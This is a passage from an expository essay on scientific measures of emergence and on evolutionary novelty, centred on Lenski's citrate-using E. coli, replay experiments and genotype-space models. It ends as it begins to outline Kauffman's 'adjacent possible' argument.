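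A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information once for every part that holds it. Suppose each of three parts holds a copy of one lasting bit and also has a private switch. The switches flip at random but always preserve their parity, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are on. If V consists of the lasting bit and the parity, it gives 2 bits about its own future. Each part gives 1 bit, the lasting one, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, even though the information about parity is purely synergistic.

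In their 2020 paper, Rosas and colleagues found positive values of Ψ in three systems. In the Game of Life, they studied colliding particles, and V recorded which kinds of particle were present. In recordings from the surface of a macaque's brain, V was a signal decoded from the recordings to track the animal's wrist. In a simulated flock, where each bird steers towards the others, aligns with its neighbours and avoids collisions, V was the flock's centre of mass, and Ψ was highest when the tendency to avoid others was moderate.

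The flock also exposed the double-counting problem, which Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, set out to fix. They add back the shared information in stages, starting with what all the parts have in common. In the three-part example, the first stage adds back the two surplus copies of the lasting bit and gives Ψ = 1, as it should. Their results for ten simulated birds and for real schools of ten sweetfish were:

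| System | Uncorrected Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, no avoidance (tight circling) | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Fish, average of six schools | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Sas and colleagues had expected the fish to resemble the moderately avoidant birds, but without the correction the fish showed no emergence. The correction also changes what a high value means. After the full correction, the tightly circling birds score higher than the moderate ones, which reverses the 2020 ranking. Sas and colleagues define redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any source gives. Under that definition, the full correction amounts to subtracting only the information from the most informative part. A flock then passes if its centre's position predicts the centre's next position better than any single bird's position does, which seems true of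 almost any cohesive group.

Ψ also depends on what counts as a part. The two switches could equally be described by the state of the first switch and whether the two match. The second variable then predicts V perfectly, and Ψ falls to zero. Individual birds or fish are natural parts, but in brain recordings the parts depend on where the electrodes are. Hoel adds that mutual information depends on the data as well as the mechanism, so a ring of gates that copy one another's values can score high or low depending on how varied its starting states are.

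### Levels that run on their own

A person can predict what a word processor will do next without knowing the voltages in the computer. In *Software in the natural world* (2024), Rosas and colleagues treat this independence from fine details as the mark of an emergent level. A level is closed if knowing the fine details doesn't improve predictions of its future beyond what its own past allows. They also require the computations at the two levels to match, which means that the epsilon-machine of the coarse process is a coarse-graining of the epsilon-machine of the fine one.

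The groups A and B in the four-state chain are closed, because once we know that the system is in A, learning that it is in state 2 doesn't help us predict what comes next. Merging states 1 and 2 in Eberhardt and Lee's first chain does not give a closed level, because the two states have different chances of moving to state 3. Closure therefore rules out a merger that increases effective information. This condition is close to Carroll and Parola's requirement that grouping the states and then running the rule should give the same result as running the rule and then grouping.

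Hoel objects that closure shows only that a description is valid, not that it adds anything. The trivial grouping of all states into one is always closed, because it leaves nothing to predict. He is right, so closure needs a further condition, such as that the level has something to predict. But closure has an advantage over the other measures, because exact closure depends only on the transition probabilities and so holds whatever the starting frequencies.

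### Drops in a curve

Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, start from a string of data and use no probabilities. They analyze the string with a curve that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov devised. A model of a string is any finite set of strings that contains it. For each number of bits α, the curve gives the base-two logarithm of the size of the smallest such model that a program of at most α bits can list.

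Suppose a string of a million bits has a 0 in every second place and coin tosses elsewhere. A very short program lists all strings of a million bits, and the logarithm of the size of that set is 1,000,000. A slightly longer program lists only the strings with a 0 in every second place, and the curve drops to 500,000. No regularities remain after that, so each extra bit of program can only specify one more coin toss, which halves the set and lowers the curve by one.

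Bédard and Bergeron define emergence as a curve with several sudden drops. Each drop marks a model that captures a regularity simpler models missed. Bédard and Bergeron prove that the height of the drop equals the amount of regularity newly captured, up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. No program can compute the curve exactly, but a program can keep improving an estimate of it, though we can never know whether the estimate is final. Bédard and Bergeron compare this to science, which also keeps finding better models.

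Their definition applies to the data, not to the thing measured. If a dishonest scientist invents the data, any emergence in them comes from the scientist's brain. The definition also gives surprising results for systems with short rules. A very short program can generate the R pentomino's complete history, as with a long run of rule 110, so the curve falls almost to zero near its start. Any separate drops there would be hard to distinguish from the error term. The six gliders do not count as a further level, because the short program already accounts for them.

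### Four states and several answers

Nearly every method gives a different result for the four-state chain. Ψ requires a system with parts, so let two switches encode the four states, with both on in state 4. Let V be whether the system is in B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, V gives 0.81 bits about its own future and each switch gives 0.31 bits about V's future, so Ψ is about 0.19. This equals the gain in effective information only by coincidence.

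| Method | Condition | Result for grouping states 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective information | Uniform setting at each scale | 0.81 → 1 bit |
| Effective information | Matching frequencies, all four states equally likely | 0.81 → 0.81 bits |
| Version 2.0 (effectiveness) | Uniform setting at each scale | 0.41 → 1 |
| Version 2.0 (effectiveness) | Matching frequencies, all four states equally likely | 0.41 → 0.81 |
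| Ψ | Two switches, all four states equally likely | 0.19 bits |
| Ψ | Recording of a single run | 0 |
| Closure | Any starting frequencies | Closed |
| Kolmogorov's curve | Record of a single long run | At most one early drop, so not emergent |

Ψ is zero for a single run because the system never leaves the group it starts in, so V never varies and there is nothing to predict. For the matching switches, Ψ has its greatest possible value, while the effective information is 1 bit with or without grouping the states by whether the switches match. Unlike effective information, Ψ depends on how a system divides into parts.

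Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, look for what such measures share. They use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. In their definition, emergence requires a permitted coarse-graining that does more than rename things and improves some chosen attribute of the description. The attribute could be effective information, Shalizi's efficiency, or something that doesn't involve change over time. In one pair of examples, they reduce 450-node networks to nine communities. Efficiency, density and clustering all rise in one network but fall in the other, whose communities form a ring.

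The framework clarifies the disagreements but does not settle them, because someone still has to choose the attribute and the permitted groupings. Liu and Zhang accept this and describe emergence as observer-dependent. They side with Hoel against Rosas and colleagues by treating closure as a check on the accuracy of a coarse description rather than as evidence of emergence.

### A better description or something new

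*Emergence as the conversion of information* describes the sceptical view that larger scales are only compressions, useful because people cannot handle all the details. The four-state chain fits that view. Its groups are sets of states that were there from the start, and anyone can deduce their behaviour from the table of probabilities with one line of arithmetic and no simulation. A system can therefore score high on any of these measures without anything being new in any of the four senses of the word. Ψ comes nearest to McKenzie's definition, since neither of the two switches has the property of matching, but matching is explicitly part of the rule for the switches.

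The scores reflect more than the observer's convenience. Once someone has fixed a grouping, whether it is closed is a fact about the system, and most groupings of most systems are not closed. Aaronson accepts that people scratch their noses because they itch and that this is the right explanation to give, but he denies that such explanations are a problem for anyone who thinks physics determines the scratching.

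To tell us about novelty, the measures would have to be applied to one system over time, whereas Sas and colleagues compare flocks with different settings. If a simulated flock started with its birds scattered and moving independently, and Ψ for its centre of mass went from zero to a lasting positive value, the change would show when collective motion first appeared in that run. The motion would be new in that sense, though the birds' rules would still determine all of it.

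## What biologists call a novelty, and one that evolved in the laboratory

Biologists have argued for decades about which products of evolution are new. Their usual examples include the turtle's shell, flowers, flight, walking on two legs, and the great tit's habit of opening milk bottles. In *What, if Anything, Is an Evolutionary Novelty?*, Pigliucci (2008) asks whether these examples have anything in common other than being of interest to biologists.

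### Which traits count

Ernst Mayr, who helped build the modern synthesis of Darwin's ideas with genetics, defined a novelty in 1963 as a new structure or property that allows a new function, which opens up a new way of life. Bird wings fit this definition well, but the small bones of the mammalian ear do not. Biologists regard their evolution from jaw bones as a clear case of novelty, yet mammals did not diversify widely until the dinosaurs had died out. Pigliucci concludes that Mayr tied novelty too closely to later success.

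Wallace Arthur's definition, from 2000, has the opposite fault. Arthur treats novelties as essentially the same as derived traits, which a group has and its ancestors lacked. Any inherited difference then qualifies, even a beetle's horns being slightly longer than its ancestor's. Nobody finds longer horns puzzling, so the definition leaves out the question that made biologists interested in novelty.

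In 1991 Gerd Müller and Günter Wagner proposed a stricter test. They counted a structure as a novelty only if the ancestral species had nothing homologous to it and the rest of the animal's own body has nothing homonomous to it. Structures are homologous if they descend from the same structure in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do, and homonomous if they are repeated parts of one body, as vertebrae are. An extra vertebra fails this test, and so do the ear bones, since they descend from jaw bones.

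The test identifies what Pigliucci considers the hard problem. He thinks the modern synthesis explains how traits spread through populations but not how they arise, except when a trait merely varies in amount. But some population geneticists think their theory covers the origin of novelties as well as that of any other trait.

The test is problematic because new structures always have precursors at some lower level, such as tissues, cells or patterns of gene activity. Treehopper insects, for example, have an elaborate "helmet" on their backs. In 2011 geneticists reported that the helmet was a modified wing appendage, but others disputed the finding. If the 2011 finding is right, the helmet evolved from an earlier structure and has a weaker claim to be a novelty, although the insect looks the same either way.

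Pigliucci's own definition allows for this. He defines a novelty as a new trait or behaviour, or a new combination of old ones, that performs a new function in the ecology of its lineage. Function is part of the definition, as it was for Mayr, but the lineage does not have to diversify afterwards.

Brigandt and Love, in *Conceptualizing Evolutionary Novelty*, doubt that one definition can serve everybody. Some definitions depend on what ancestors had, and others on what the trait makes possible. The biologist Sean Rice says that a novel trait appears when enough of its variation becomes heritable for selection or chance to change it, so a trait can become a novelty by this definition without looking any different. Brigandt and Love suggest using "novelty" as the name for a set of linked problems: how a structure forms in the embryo, which ancestors had what, and what advantage the change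 gave. A good explanation has to cover both form and function, whichever traits count as novel.

This is sensible advice for organising research, since a biologist can explain the treehopper's helmet without first deciding whether to call it novel. But it doesn't settle whether anything new appeared. Brigandt and Love themselves remark that a novelty may stop seeming novel once somebody has explained its origin, which is a good reason to separate whether a thing is new from whether its appearance still puzzles us.

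### Appearing, succeeding and preparing the ground

The palaeontologist Douglas Erwin thinks biologists often use one word for two events. In *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, Erwin (2017) separates them by adapting the economist Joseph Schumpeter's distinction between invention and innovation. Schumpeter's distinction is roughly the difference between a patent and a product that changes the market. In biology, a novelty is a distinct new character that ancestral species lacked. Feathers are a novelty, but the many kinds of feather are only different states of that character. An innovation is a novelty with so much ecological or evolutionary impact that removing the organisms that have it would noticeably change the network of species around them.

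Grasses show how far apart in time the two events can be. They appeared about 55 million years ago and had split into their major groups at least 25 million years before grasslands became widespread. Sediments from the period in between contain the distinctive silica grains that grasses make, so the plants were there but mattered little, and the gap isn't due to missing fossils. When grasslands did spread, they changed regional climates and favoured grazing animals.

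Erwin's book *The Origins of the New* (2026) adds a third event, potentiation. In a review of the book, Kempes describes it as small evolutionary events that make a later novelty possible. Erwin gives the example of distal enhancers in a Nautilus interview, *Where Does Novelty Come From?* An enhancer is a short stretch of DNA that, when active, prompts the cell to read a gene. In most organisms it lies close to the gene, but animals also have distal enhancers, which can be tens of thousands of DNA letters away. With several of these, an animal can use one gene in many places in the body. Erwin says that all animals have had distal enhancers for some 600 million years. He says that flies, molluscs and vertebrates use them constantly, but sponges, jellyfish and corals do not use them.

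Erwin said no when asked whether anyone can identify potentiation before the novelty it leads to. This makes the idea hard to test on fossils, because almost any ancestral feature can look like preparation in hindsight. A test needs living ancestors from before and after the supposed potentiation, which researchers can revive from frozen samples of a laboratory population.

### One cloudy flask

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. They were genetically identical except for one harmless marker that distinguished six from the other six. Each lives in a flask of weak glucose solution. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population into fresh solution, where the cells go through six or seven generations. The bacteria reproduce without exchanging genes, so all the variation comes from new mutations.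 The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive the cells at any time.

The solution also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces this to a recipe from the 1940s. The bacteriologist Bernard Davis had added citrate because it made penicillin kill bacteria more efficiently, and later researchers saw no reason to reduce it. *E. coli* cannot live on citrate when oxygen is present, a trait microbiologists use to identify the species. The obstacle is getting the citrate into the cell, where enzymes can process it. A gene called citT encodes a protein that carries it in, but the cells seem to switch that gene on only when there is no oxygen.

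For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used the citrate. By then each had produced billions of mutations, enough for every ordinary single-letter DNA change to have occurred many times.

On 25 January 2003 Tim Cooper was doing the daily transfer when he noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Earlier cloudy flasks had all contained contaminants, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within weeks the flask was cloudy again. Its cells had the ancestor's markers and two mutations found only in that population, and they grew on citrate alone.

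Blount and his colleagues tested 1,280 clones (single cells grown into colonies) from the frozen samples. They found no citrate users up to generation 31,000, and about 0.5% at generation 31,500. The share rose to 15%, then 19%, before falling to 1.1% at generation 33,000. The early citrate users grew extremely slowly on citrate, and other cells had probably gained a mutation that made them better at competing for glucose. The population grew several-fold only after generation 33,000, when some citrate users had become much better at using citrate. In Erwin's terms, the trait was a novelty by generation 31,500 and became an innovation about 1,500 generations, or more than seven months, later.

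### Running it again from the freezer

A trait that appears once in twelve populations after such a long time might need a single, extraordinarily rare mutation. In that case, cells from any stage of the population's history should gain it equally rarely. Or the trait might depend on mutations that came earlier, and then cells from later stages should gain it more often. To find out, Blount and his colleagues revived clones from up to thirteen points in the history of the population and let them evolve again:

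| Replay | What the researchers did | Number of replays | New citrate users | Generation of the revived clones that gained the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flasks | Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Plates, smaller run | Cells left on citrate plates for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| Plates, larger run | About 40 trillion cells left on citrate plates for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

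No clone from before generation 20,000 gained the ability to use citrate. If the starting generation made no difference, results that favored later generations this strongly would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in the flask run, less than 0.1% in the smaller plate run, and about 8% in the larger plate run. The larger plate run is weaker evidence because one clone from generation 20,000 produced two of its eight citrate users. For the three runs combined, the probability of such a result by chance is less than one in ten thousand.

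Blount concludes that at least one mutation had potentiated the population by generation 20,000. This is potentiation in Erwin's sense, and researchers could test for it in a way that is impossible with fossils. But they had to know which novelty to look for, so Erwin's point about hindsight still applies.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Blount's group retested seven clones that had produced citrate users, and only two of 280 cultures did so again, which suggests a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells gained the trait, which puts the ancestor's rate below about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. History may have raised the rate a little less than twofold or a great deal more. Ordinary single-letter mutations occur at nearly a thousand times either rate. The potentiated clones regained the ability to use the sugar arabinose at the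 same rate as the ancestor, so they did not mutate faster in general.

### An old gene behind a new switch

Sequencing 29 clones revealed the mutation that first gave the trait. The cell had copied a stretch of its DNA and left the copy right beside the original. A promoter is the place where a cell starts reading a gene, and the copied stretch contained citT followed by the promoter of a different gene, rnk, which is active when oxygen is present. Reading runs from left to right:

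```
before:   citT   rnk promoter >
after:    citT   rnk promoter >   citT   rnk promoter >
```

The change put a copy of citT to the right of the rnk promoter, where there had been none, so the cell made the transporter in air. The sequence of citT itself did not have to change. Later mutations added more copies of the new arrangement, which strengthened the trait.

This duplication was not enough for good growth. The transporter brings in citrate by letting out succinate, which is also food. In 2014 Erik Quandt and colleagues found a later mutation that made cells produce more of another transporter, DctA, which brings the succinate back in. Strains with only these two changes used citrate fully. The potentiating mutations must therefore have helped the population evolve the trait without being part of its machinery.

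One of them was in gltA, the gene for citrate synthase, an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. In 2015 Quandt's group found that this mutation made the enzyme more active and helped the cells grow on acetate, a waste product of glucose. It also kept the first weak citrate users from dying out. Once the cells had become better at using citrate, the mutation became harmful, and a second wave of gltA mutations pushed the enzyme's activity below its original level. Nothing about the first mutation's benefit on acetate indicated that it would later matter for citrate.

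Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the duplication into clones from across the first 31,500 generations. It gave a slight advantage even in the original ancestor, but many other available mutations improved growth on glucose more, and cells with those would have outcompeted the first citrate users. The duplication was harmful in some later clones, then became useful again later still, when the population was improving more slowly. This changes the meaning of potentiation somewhat. The 2008 replays measured how often citrate users arose, but much of the delay seems to have been a wait for conditions in which a weak citrate user could survive.

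After the trait evolved, cells that could not use citrate survived because they competed better for glucose. When Blount's group mixed the two types in different proportions, all the mixtures moved towards the same balance, with the glucose specialists at about 1%. Caroline Turner and colleagues reported in 2023 that the citrate users release succinate and related acids, which both types evolved to eat. The flask began with one limiting food and became a small ecosystem with at least five. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, moved citrate users into a solution without glucose for 2,500 generations. The cells adapted quickly, but many still died, so the species seems poorly suited to its new food.

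### Citrate use in as few as twelve generations

In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich challenged the idea that the trait needed a special history to evolve. They grew several strains of *E. coli* with citrate as the main food, sometimes adding a trace of glucose or glycerol. Citrate users evolved independently 46 times. The fastest appeared after about 12 generations, and further improvements followed within 100. Strains without citT never gained the trait. The four mutants they sequenced had extra copies of citT and rearrangements that put it under a new promoter, as in Lenski's population. Van Hofwegen's team concluded that the long delay was an artefact of Lenski's conditions and that no new genetic information had evolved.

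The letter *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* defends this work and points to a precedent. In 1982 Barry Hall isolated a citrate-using mutant of *E. coli* in 14 days, compared with 15 years in Lenski's laboratory. Blount had cited Hall's mutant as the only one then known to have arisen spontaneously.

John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin, in a commentary on the 2016 paper, also blamed weak selection. In Lenski's flasks, cells that use citrate poorly benefit from it only between the time the glucose runs out and the next transfer, so they gain very little each day. Blount and Lenski replied that they had claimed evolution was contingent under the conditions of their own experiment, and had never said that the trait could not arise faster under others.

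That reply seems right, because a trait that evolves quickly in one environment may still have depended on history in another. But the critics' result does rule out one popular reading of the experiment, that the trait is nearly impossible for *E. coli* and needed a unique chain of accidents.

Direct selection cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Blount's plates also offered citrate as the only food, for up to 59 days, and trillions of ancestral cells produced no mutants that could grow on it. The results possibly differ because Van Hofwegen's cultures let cells with a few extra copies of citT multiply slowly and pick up more, whereas such cells might never have formed a visible colony among the billions on Blount's plates. Growing Lenski's ancestor and the potentiated clones side by side by Van Hofwegen's method would test whether history matters there too. If it does, the potentiated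 clones should gain the trait sooner.

### Is citrate use a novelty?

The definitions disagree about citrate use, even though geneticists know the change in the DNA exactly:

| Definition | Is citrate use a novelty? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mayr | Yes | It opened a food supply that the population had never used |
| Arthur | Yes | The ancestor lacked it |
| Müller and Wagner | No | The transporter descends from the ancestor's, and the second citT repeats the one beside it |
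| Pigliucci | Yes | Old parts in a new combination perform a new ecological function |
| Erwin, novelty | Arguable | The control of the gene is new, but the transporter is not |
| Erwin, innovation | Yes, after generation 33,000 | It transformed the community in the flask |

Two of these answers depend on how strictly one reads the definition. Pigliucci interprets Mayr as requiring a whole group to diversify, which a single population of bacteria has hardly done. Müller and Wagner wrote about bodily structures, so applying their test to a gene extends it beyond the cases they discussed.

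The disagreement is mostly about which part of the cell to consider. The transporter protein was old, but the ancestor's genome did not have citT behind the rnk promoter, so that arrangement was new. The ability to grow on citrate in air was new to this lineage, though Hall's mutant had it decades earlier, and the ancestor could presumably already ferment citrate without oxygen. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues say that no new genetic information evolved, they are talking about the transporter. They are right about that, but the arrangement of citT was still new.

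The trait was also foreseeable. In 1998 Klaas Pos and colleagues gave *E. coli* many copies of citT that were always switched on, and the bacteria grew on citrate in air. So five years before the flask turned cloudy, biologists knew of a change that would produce the trait, though they could not have known in which population such a change would occur, or when.

### What replays can and cannot show

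In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos distinguish two meanings of "contingent". An outcome may be unpredictable even from identical starting points, or it may depend on particular earlier events. Lenski's twelve flasks showed that citrate use was contingent in the first sense, and the revived clones showed that it was also contingent in the second.

In most other respects the twelve populations evolved alike. All of them became better at growing on glucose, evolved larger cells, and lost the ability to use the sugar ribose. Blount and colleagues find the same pattern across many experiments. Populations that start out the same tend to end up similarly fit, but differ more in the mutations that got them there.

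The best comparison is phage lambda, a virus whose new ability evolved often. Lambda infects *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. In 2012 Justin Meyer and colleagues grew the virus with bacteria that evolved to make less LamB. In 24 of 96 populations, the virus evolved within weeks to enter through a different surface protein, OmpF. Each time, this took four mutations in nearly the same places in the gene for its attachment protein. The early mutations spread because they improved attachment to LamB, and they also helped make it possible to use OmpF.

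So the lambda case has potentiation too, but selection made the preparatory steps likely because they were beneficial in themselves. The outcome still depended on history, since the virus failed to evolve the new route where the bacteria had gained certain other mutations, some of which disabled a channel the virus uses to get its DNA inside.

Both cases are novelties by Pigliucci's definition, because both put old proteins to a new ecological use. One arose within weeks in a quarter of the populations, and the other arose in one of twelve populations over more than 80,000 generations. So how often a trait evolves is a poor guide to whether it is new. This is also true over geological time, as the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that at least 55 of the 78 major innovations he listed had evolved more than once. The other 23 are older on average, so extinction and gaps in the fossil record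 may have hidden repeated origins.

Contingency and repetition can also occur together. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, followed five populations that received no new food for six years. In the populations that had not evolved unusually high mutation rates, nearly nine-tenths of mutations fell in regions that had mutated in more than one population, though these regions made up only about 6% of the genome. In about a third of these regions, mutations were associated with mutations elsewhere, often in a consistent order. Many mutations therefore seem to depend on earlier ones, which also recur across populations. The associations are statistical, and unlike Blount's group, Zion and colleagues did not rerun evolution from before and after each mutation.

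Replays can also suggest that an outcome was an accident. After more than 10,000 generations alongside the citrate users, the glucose specialists in Lenski's flask died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski restarted the community from samples frozen shortly before the extinction. The specialists survived in these replays, so some disturbance in the laboratory probably killed the originals.

Replays cannot detect a novelty that nobody is looking for. Blount's plates reveal only cells that grow on citrate. They would not have shown that two types of bacteria have lived together in another of Lenski's flasks since before generation 6,000, one growing faster on glucose and the other better at scavenging from dead cells.

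An unrepeatable result does not show that a trait was impossible to deduce from the cells and their chemistry. A replay starts with the same cells, but new random mutations occur in them. In Bedau's terms, it has the same starting state and a different list of chance events. Replays measure how much the outcome depends on that list. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the flask could have failed to turn cloudy given the same mutations in the same order.

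## Whether evolution searches a space of possibilities fixed in advance

The citrate-using bacteria in Lenski's flask had genomes made of the same four DNA letters as their ancestor's. In principle, someone could have listed every possible genome up to the length of theirs before the experiment began, and theirs would have been on the list. Many biologists picture all of evolution this way. Each possible genome is a point in a space, whether or not any organism ever has it, and evolution reaches a tiny fraction of the points.

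The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman thinks that evolution creates possibilities nobody could have listed beforehand, and that no law therefore fixes its course. If he is right, the earlier space of possibilities did not contain living things, so they are new in a way that gliders in Conway's Game of Life are not.

### A library of sequences

Erwin traces the idea of a space of possibilities to a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1879. The player changes one letter at a time and must make a real word at every step, so "head" becomes "tail" by way of heal, teal, tell and tall. The space contains all 26⁴ = 456,976 strings of four letters, and strings that differ in one letter are neighbours. In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith described proteins in the same way, with amino acids as the letters. Selection tends to remove organisms whose proteins don't work, much as the puzzle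 forbids nonsense words. Maynard Smith suggested that working proteins are connected by paths in which each step changes one amino acid and gives another working protein.

The biologist Andreas Wagner calls such spaces "nature's libraries" and considers them timeless. The comparison brings to mind Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", in which a library holds every possible book of 410 pages. Each page has 40 lines of about 80 characters, drawn from 25 symbols, so the number of books has about 1.8 million digits. One book is a perfect catalogue of the library, but the librarians cannot tell it from the countless false ones, and they spend their lives opening books of gibberish. If the library of genomes is like this, blind mutation should find nothing useful.

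### Why a blind search can succeed

RNA is the easiest molecule on which to test this worry. A strand is a chain of four kinds of letter, and it folds because some letters pair with others. Programs can work out the flat pattern of pairs from the sequence, so researchers can compare sequences with the shapes they produce. Erwin's example is a strand of 100 letters. Each letter can change into three others, so a sequence has 300 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences.

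The space is so large that a search for one particular sequence would be hopeless, but any two sequences in it are at most 100 changes apart. Many RNA sequences also fold into the same shape, and single mutations often link them into a genotype network, a set of sequences that share a function. A population can drift a long way through this network while its RNA keeps working.

Drift matters because it changes which shapes the next mutation can produce. Suppose one letter changes and the shape stays the same. Of the new sequence's 300 neighbours, 297 were previously two mutations away. Some of them may fold into shapes that no single mutation could have produced before. Mutations with no visible effect can therefore allow a later mutation to have one, which is a form of potentiation.

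Some shapes are still much easier to reach than others. Erwin compares them to countries. A step across the French border is likely to land in Germany and unlikely to land in Monaco, but every step out of Monaco lands in France. Similarly, one shape may often mutate into another that rarely mutates back. The model is limited to the flat pattern of pairs and to strands of a fixed length.

Hosseini, Barve and Wagner (2015), in *Exhaustive Analysis of a Genotype Space Comprising 10^15 Central Carbon Metabolisms*, took 51 chemical reactions that cells use to process carbon and considered every possible subset of them, which gives 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, metabolisms. For each one they predicted whether the reactions could supply everything a cell needs to grow on each of ten foods. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of these foods. The metabolisms that can grow on any one combination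 are a tiny fraction of the space, but for some combinations there are more than a billion of them. A billion is about one in two million, so a metabolism chosen at random would almost certainly not be among them, while a lineage that already has one has a great many others it could evolve into.

This space was fixed in advance because Hosseini and colleagues fixed it, by choosing the reactions and the foods.

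### Abilities that nobody selected for

Biologists call a trait an exaptation when it comes to serve a use other than the one it evolved for. Feathers, for example, seem to have provided insulation before any animal used them to fly. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) studied how often such abilities arise without being selected for. They simulated metabolism as a network of reactions and randomised the reactions, requiring only that each network could sustain life on one chosen food. Then they tested whether the networks could also sustain life on other foods.

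The networks could typically live on several foods they had not been selected to use. A network selected to live on glucose could also live on as many as 44 other foods. Wagner told the Santa Fe Institute that "exaptations exceed adaptations several-fold", and larger networks had more exaptations. This is probably because foods share chemical pathways. A network that breaks down glucose makes many intermediate substances, and it needs little extra machinery to use a food that turns into one of them.

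These abilities are only potential, because a network counts as viable on a food if its reactions could support growth, assuming that the cell takes in the food and switches on the right genes. Lenski's bacteria, for example, had the enzymes for citrate from the start but could not grow on it in air because one gene was switched off.

Some abilities need two new reactions, but a lineage that moved between environments could sometimes pick them up one at a time, so blind mutation would not have to produce both at once. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* lists 538 such pairs of reactions in a simulated metabolism. For 40% of them, one of the two reactions alone was enough for growth in at least one of 321 other environments.

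### Copied genes and borrowed ones

A mutation that adapts a protein to a new task may impair its old one. Tomanek (2024), in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*, calls this an adaptive conflict. In 1970 Susumu Ohno proposed that gene duplication resolves the conflict, because one copy can keep doing the old job while the other is free to change. But harmful mutations are far more common than useful ones, so the spare copy may well stop working before it evolves a useful new function.

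Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, gave *E. coli* either one or exactly two working copies of a gene for a protein that glows both green and blue. They then put the populations through five rounds of mutation and selection. In the populations selected for green light, these were the main results:

| | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
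| Cells that stopped glowing after the first mutations | 73.7% | 59% |
| Genetic diversity | Lower | Higher |
| Gain in brightness relative to the ancestor | Greater in rounds 1, 2 and 5 | No greater in any round |

The second copy gave protection, as Ohno predicted. If one copy fails 74% of the time, both should fail about 55% of the time (0.74²), which is close to what happened. But the extra diversity did not speed up evolution. After one round, 38% of the cells with two copies had one that no longer worked, and after four rounds 81% did.

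Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, conclude that duplication "enables but does not guarantee innovation". The experiment is a hard test of Ohno's hypothesis in one respect, because it held the number of copies at two, while in nature a useful gene can go on multiplying. It is also a limited test, because the ancestral protein already glowed green and was selected only to glow more. The duplication in Lenski's flask helped in a different way, by putting an unchanged gene under new regulatory control.

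Evolution can also put a gene that already has one function to a new use, which biologists call co-option. *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* (Taylor and Rice, 2026) describes experiments with a soil bacterium that swims using a flagellum, a rotating tail. The researchers deleted the regulator that switches on the flagellum genes and left the bacteria where they had to swim to reach food. The bacteria were swimming again in as little as 96 hours. In every population, a regulator of nitrogen uptake had taken over the deleted regulator's role. One mutation made it so active that it began to switch on the flagellum genes weakly, and a second redirected it towards them.

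When the researchers deleted the nitrogen regulator too, a different relative replaced it. With all three gone, no replacement evolved in six weeks. The original regulator belongs to a family of 22, so anyone could have listed the candidates beforehand, but neither the list nor the candidates' similarity to the original in sequence or structure would have shown which would succeed. How easily mutations could raise a regulator's activity mattered more. When the researchers raised activity artificially, six other members of the family could also replace the original.

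Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2025) extend this to whole body parts in *A simple model reveals why complex evolutionary innovations follow predictable paths*. In their model, regulator genes determine which part a group of cells becomes, such as a forelimb or a hindlimb, and effector genes determine its size and shape. Two existing parts can evolve differences when their effectors respond differently to the regulators. A part can also switch to an identity that the body already has, as when beetles that lose one regulator grow forewings in place of hindwings. A new combination of regulator levels has to evolve to produce a wholly new identity.

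In the last case the model reduces to a set of linear equations, one for each trait that selection acts on. If there are two regulators, with levels x and y, and one trait requires x + y = 10, countless pairs of levels satisfy it. If a second trait requires x − y = 2, only x = 6 and y = 4 satisfy both. The more traits selection acts on in a new part, the fewer combinations of levels can produce it, so separate lineages should end up using the same genes. In simulations with 50 regulators, lineages differed most when selection acted on 15 to 20 traits and became more alike beyond that. Jiang and colleagues think this explains why complex organs that evolved independently often depend on the same regulators.

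In this model, a new identity is a new combination of values for 50 variables that were there from the start. The model explains why evolution repeats itself within a space of possibilities, but not where the variables came from.

### Kauffman's argument in steps

Kauffman uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what now exists. Each new thing brings further things within reach, so the adjacent possible changes as evolution proceeds. That much fits the library picture, in which moving to a new sequence also changes the neighbours. Kauffman adds that nobody can say beforehand what the adjacent possible contains. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, and Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, give the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

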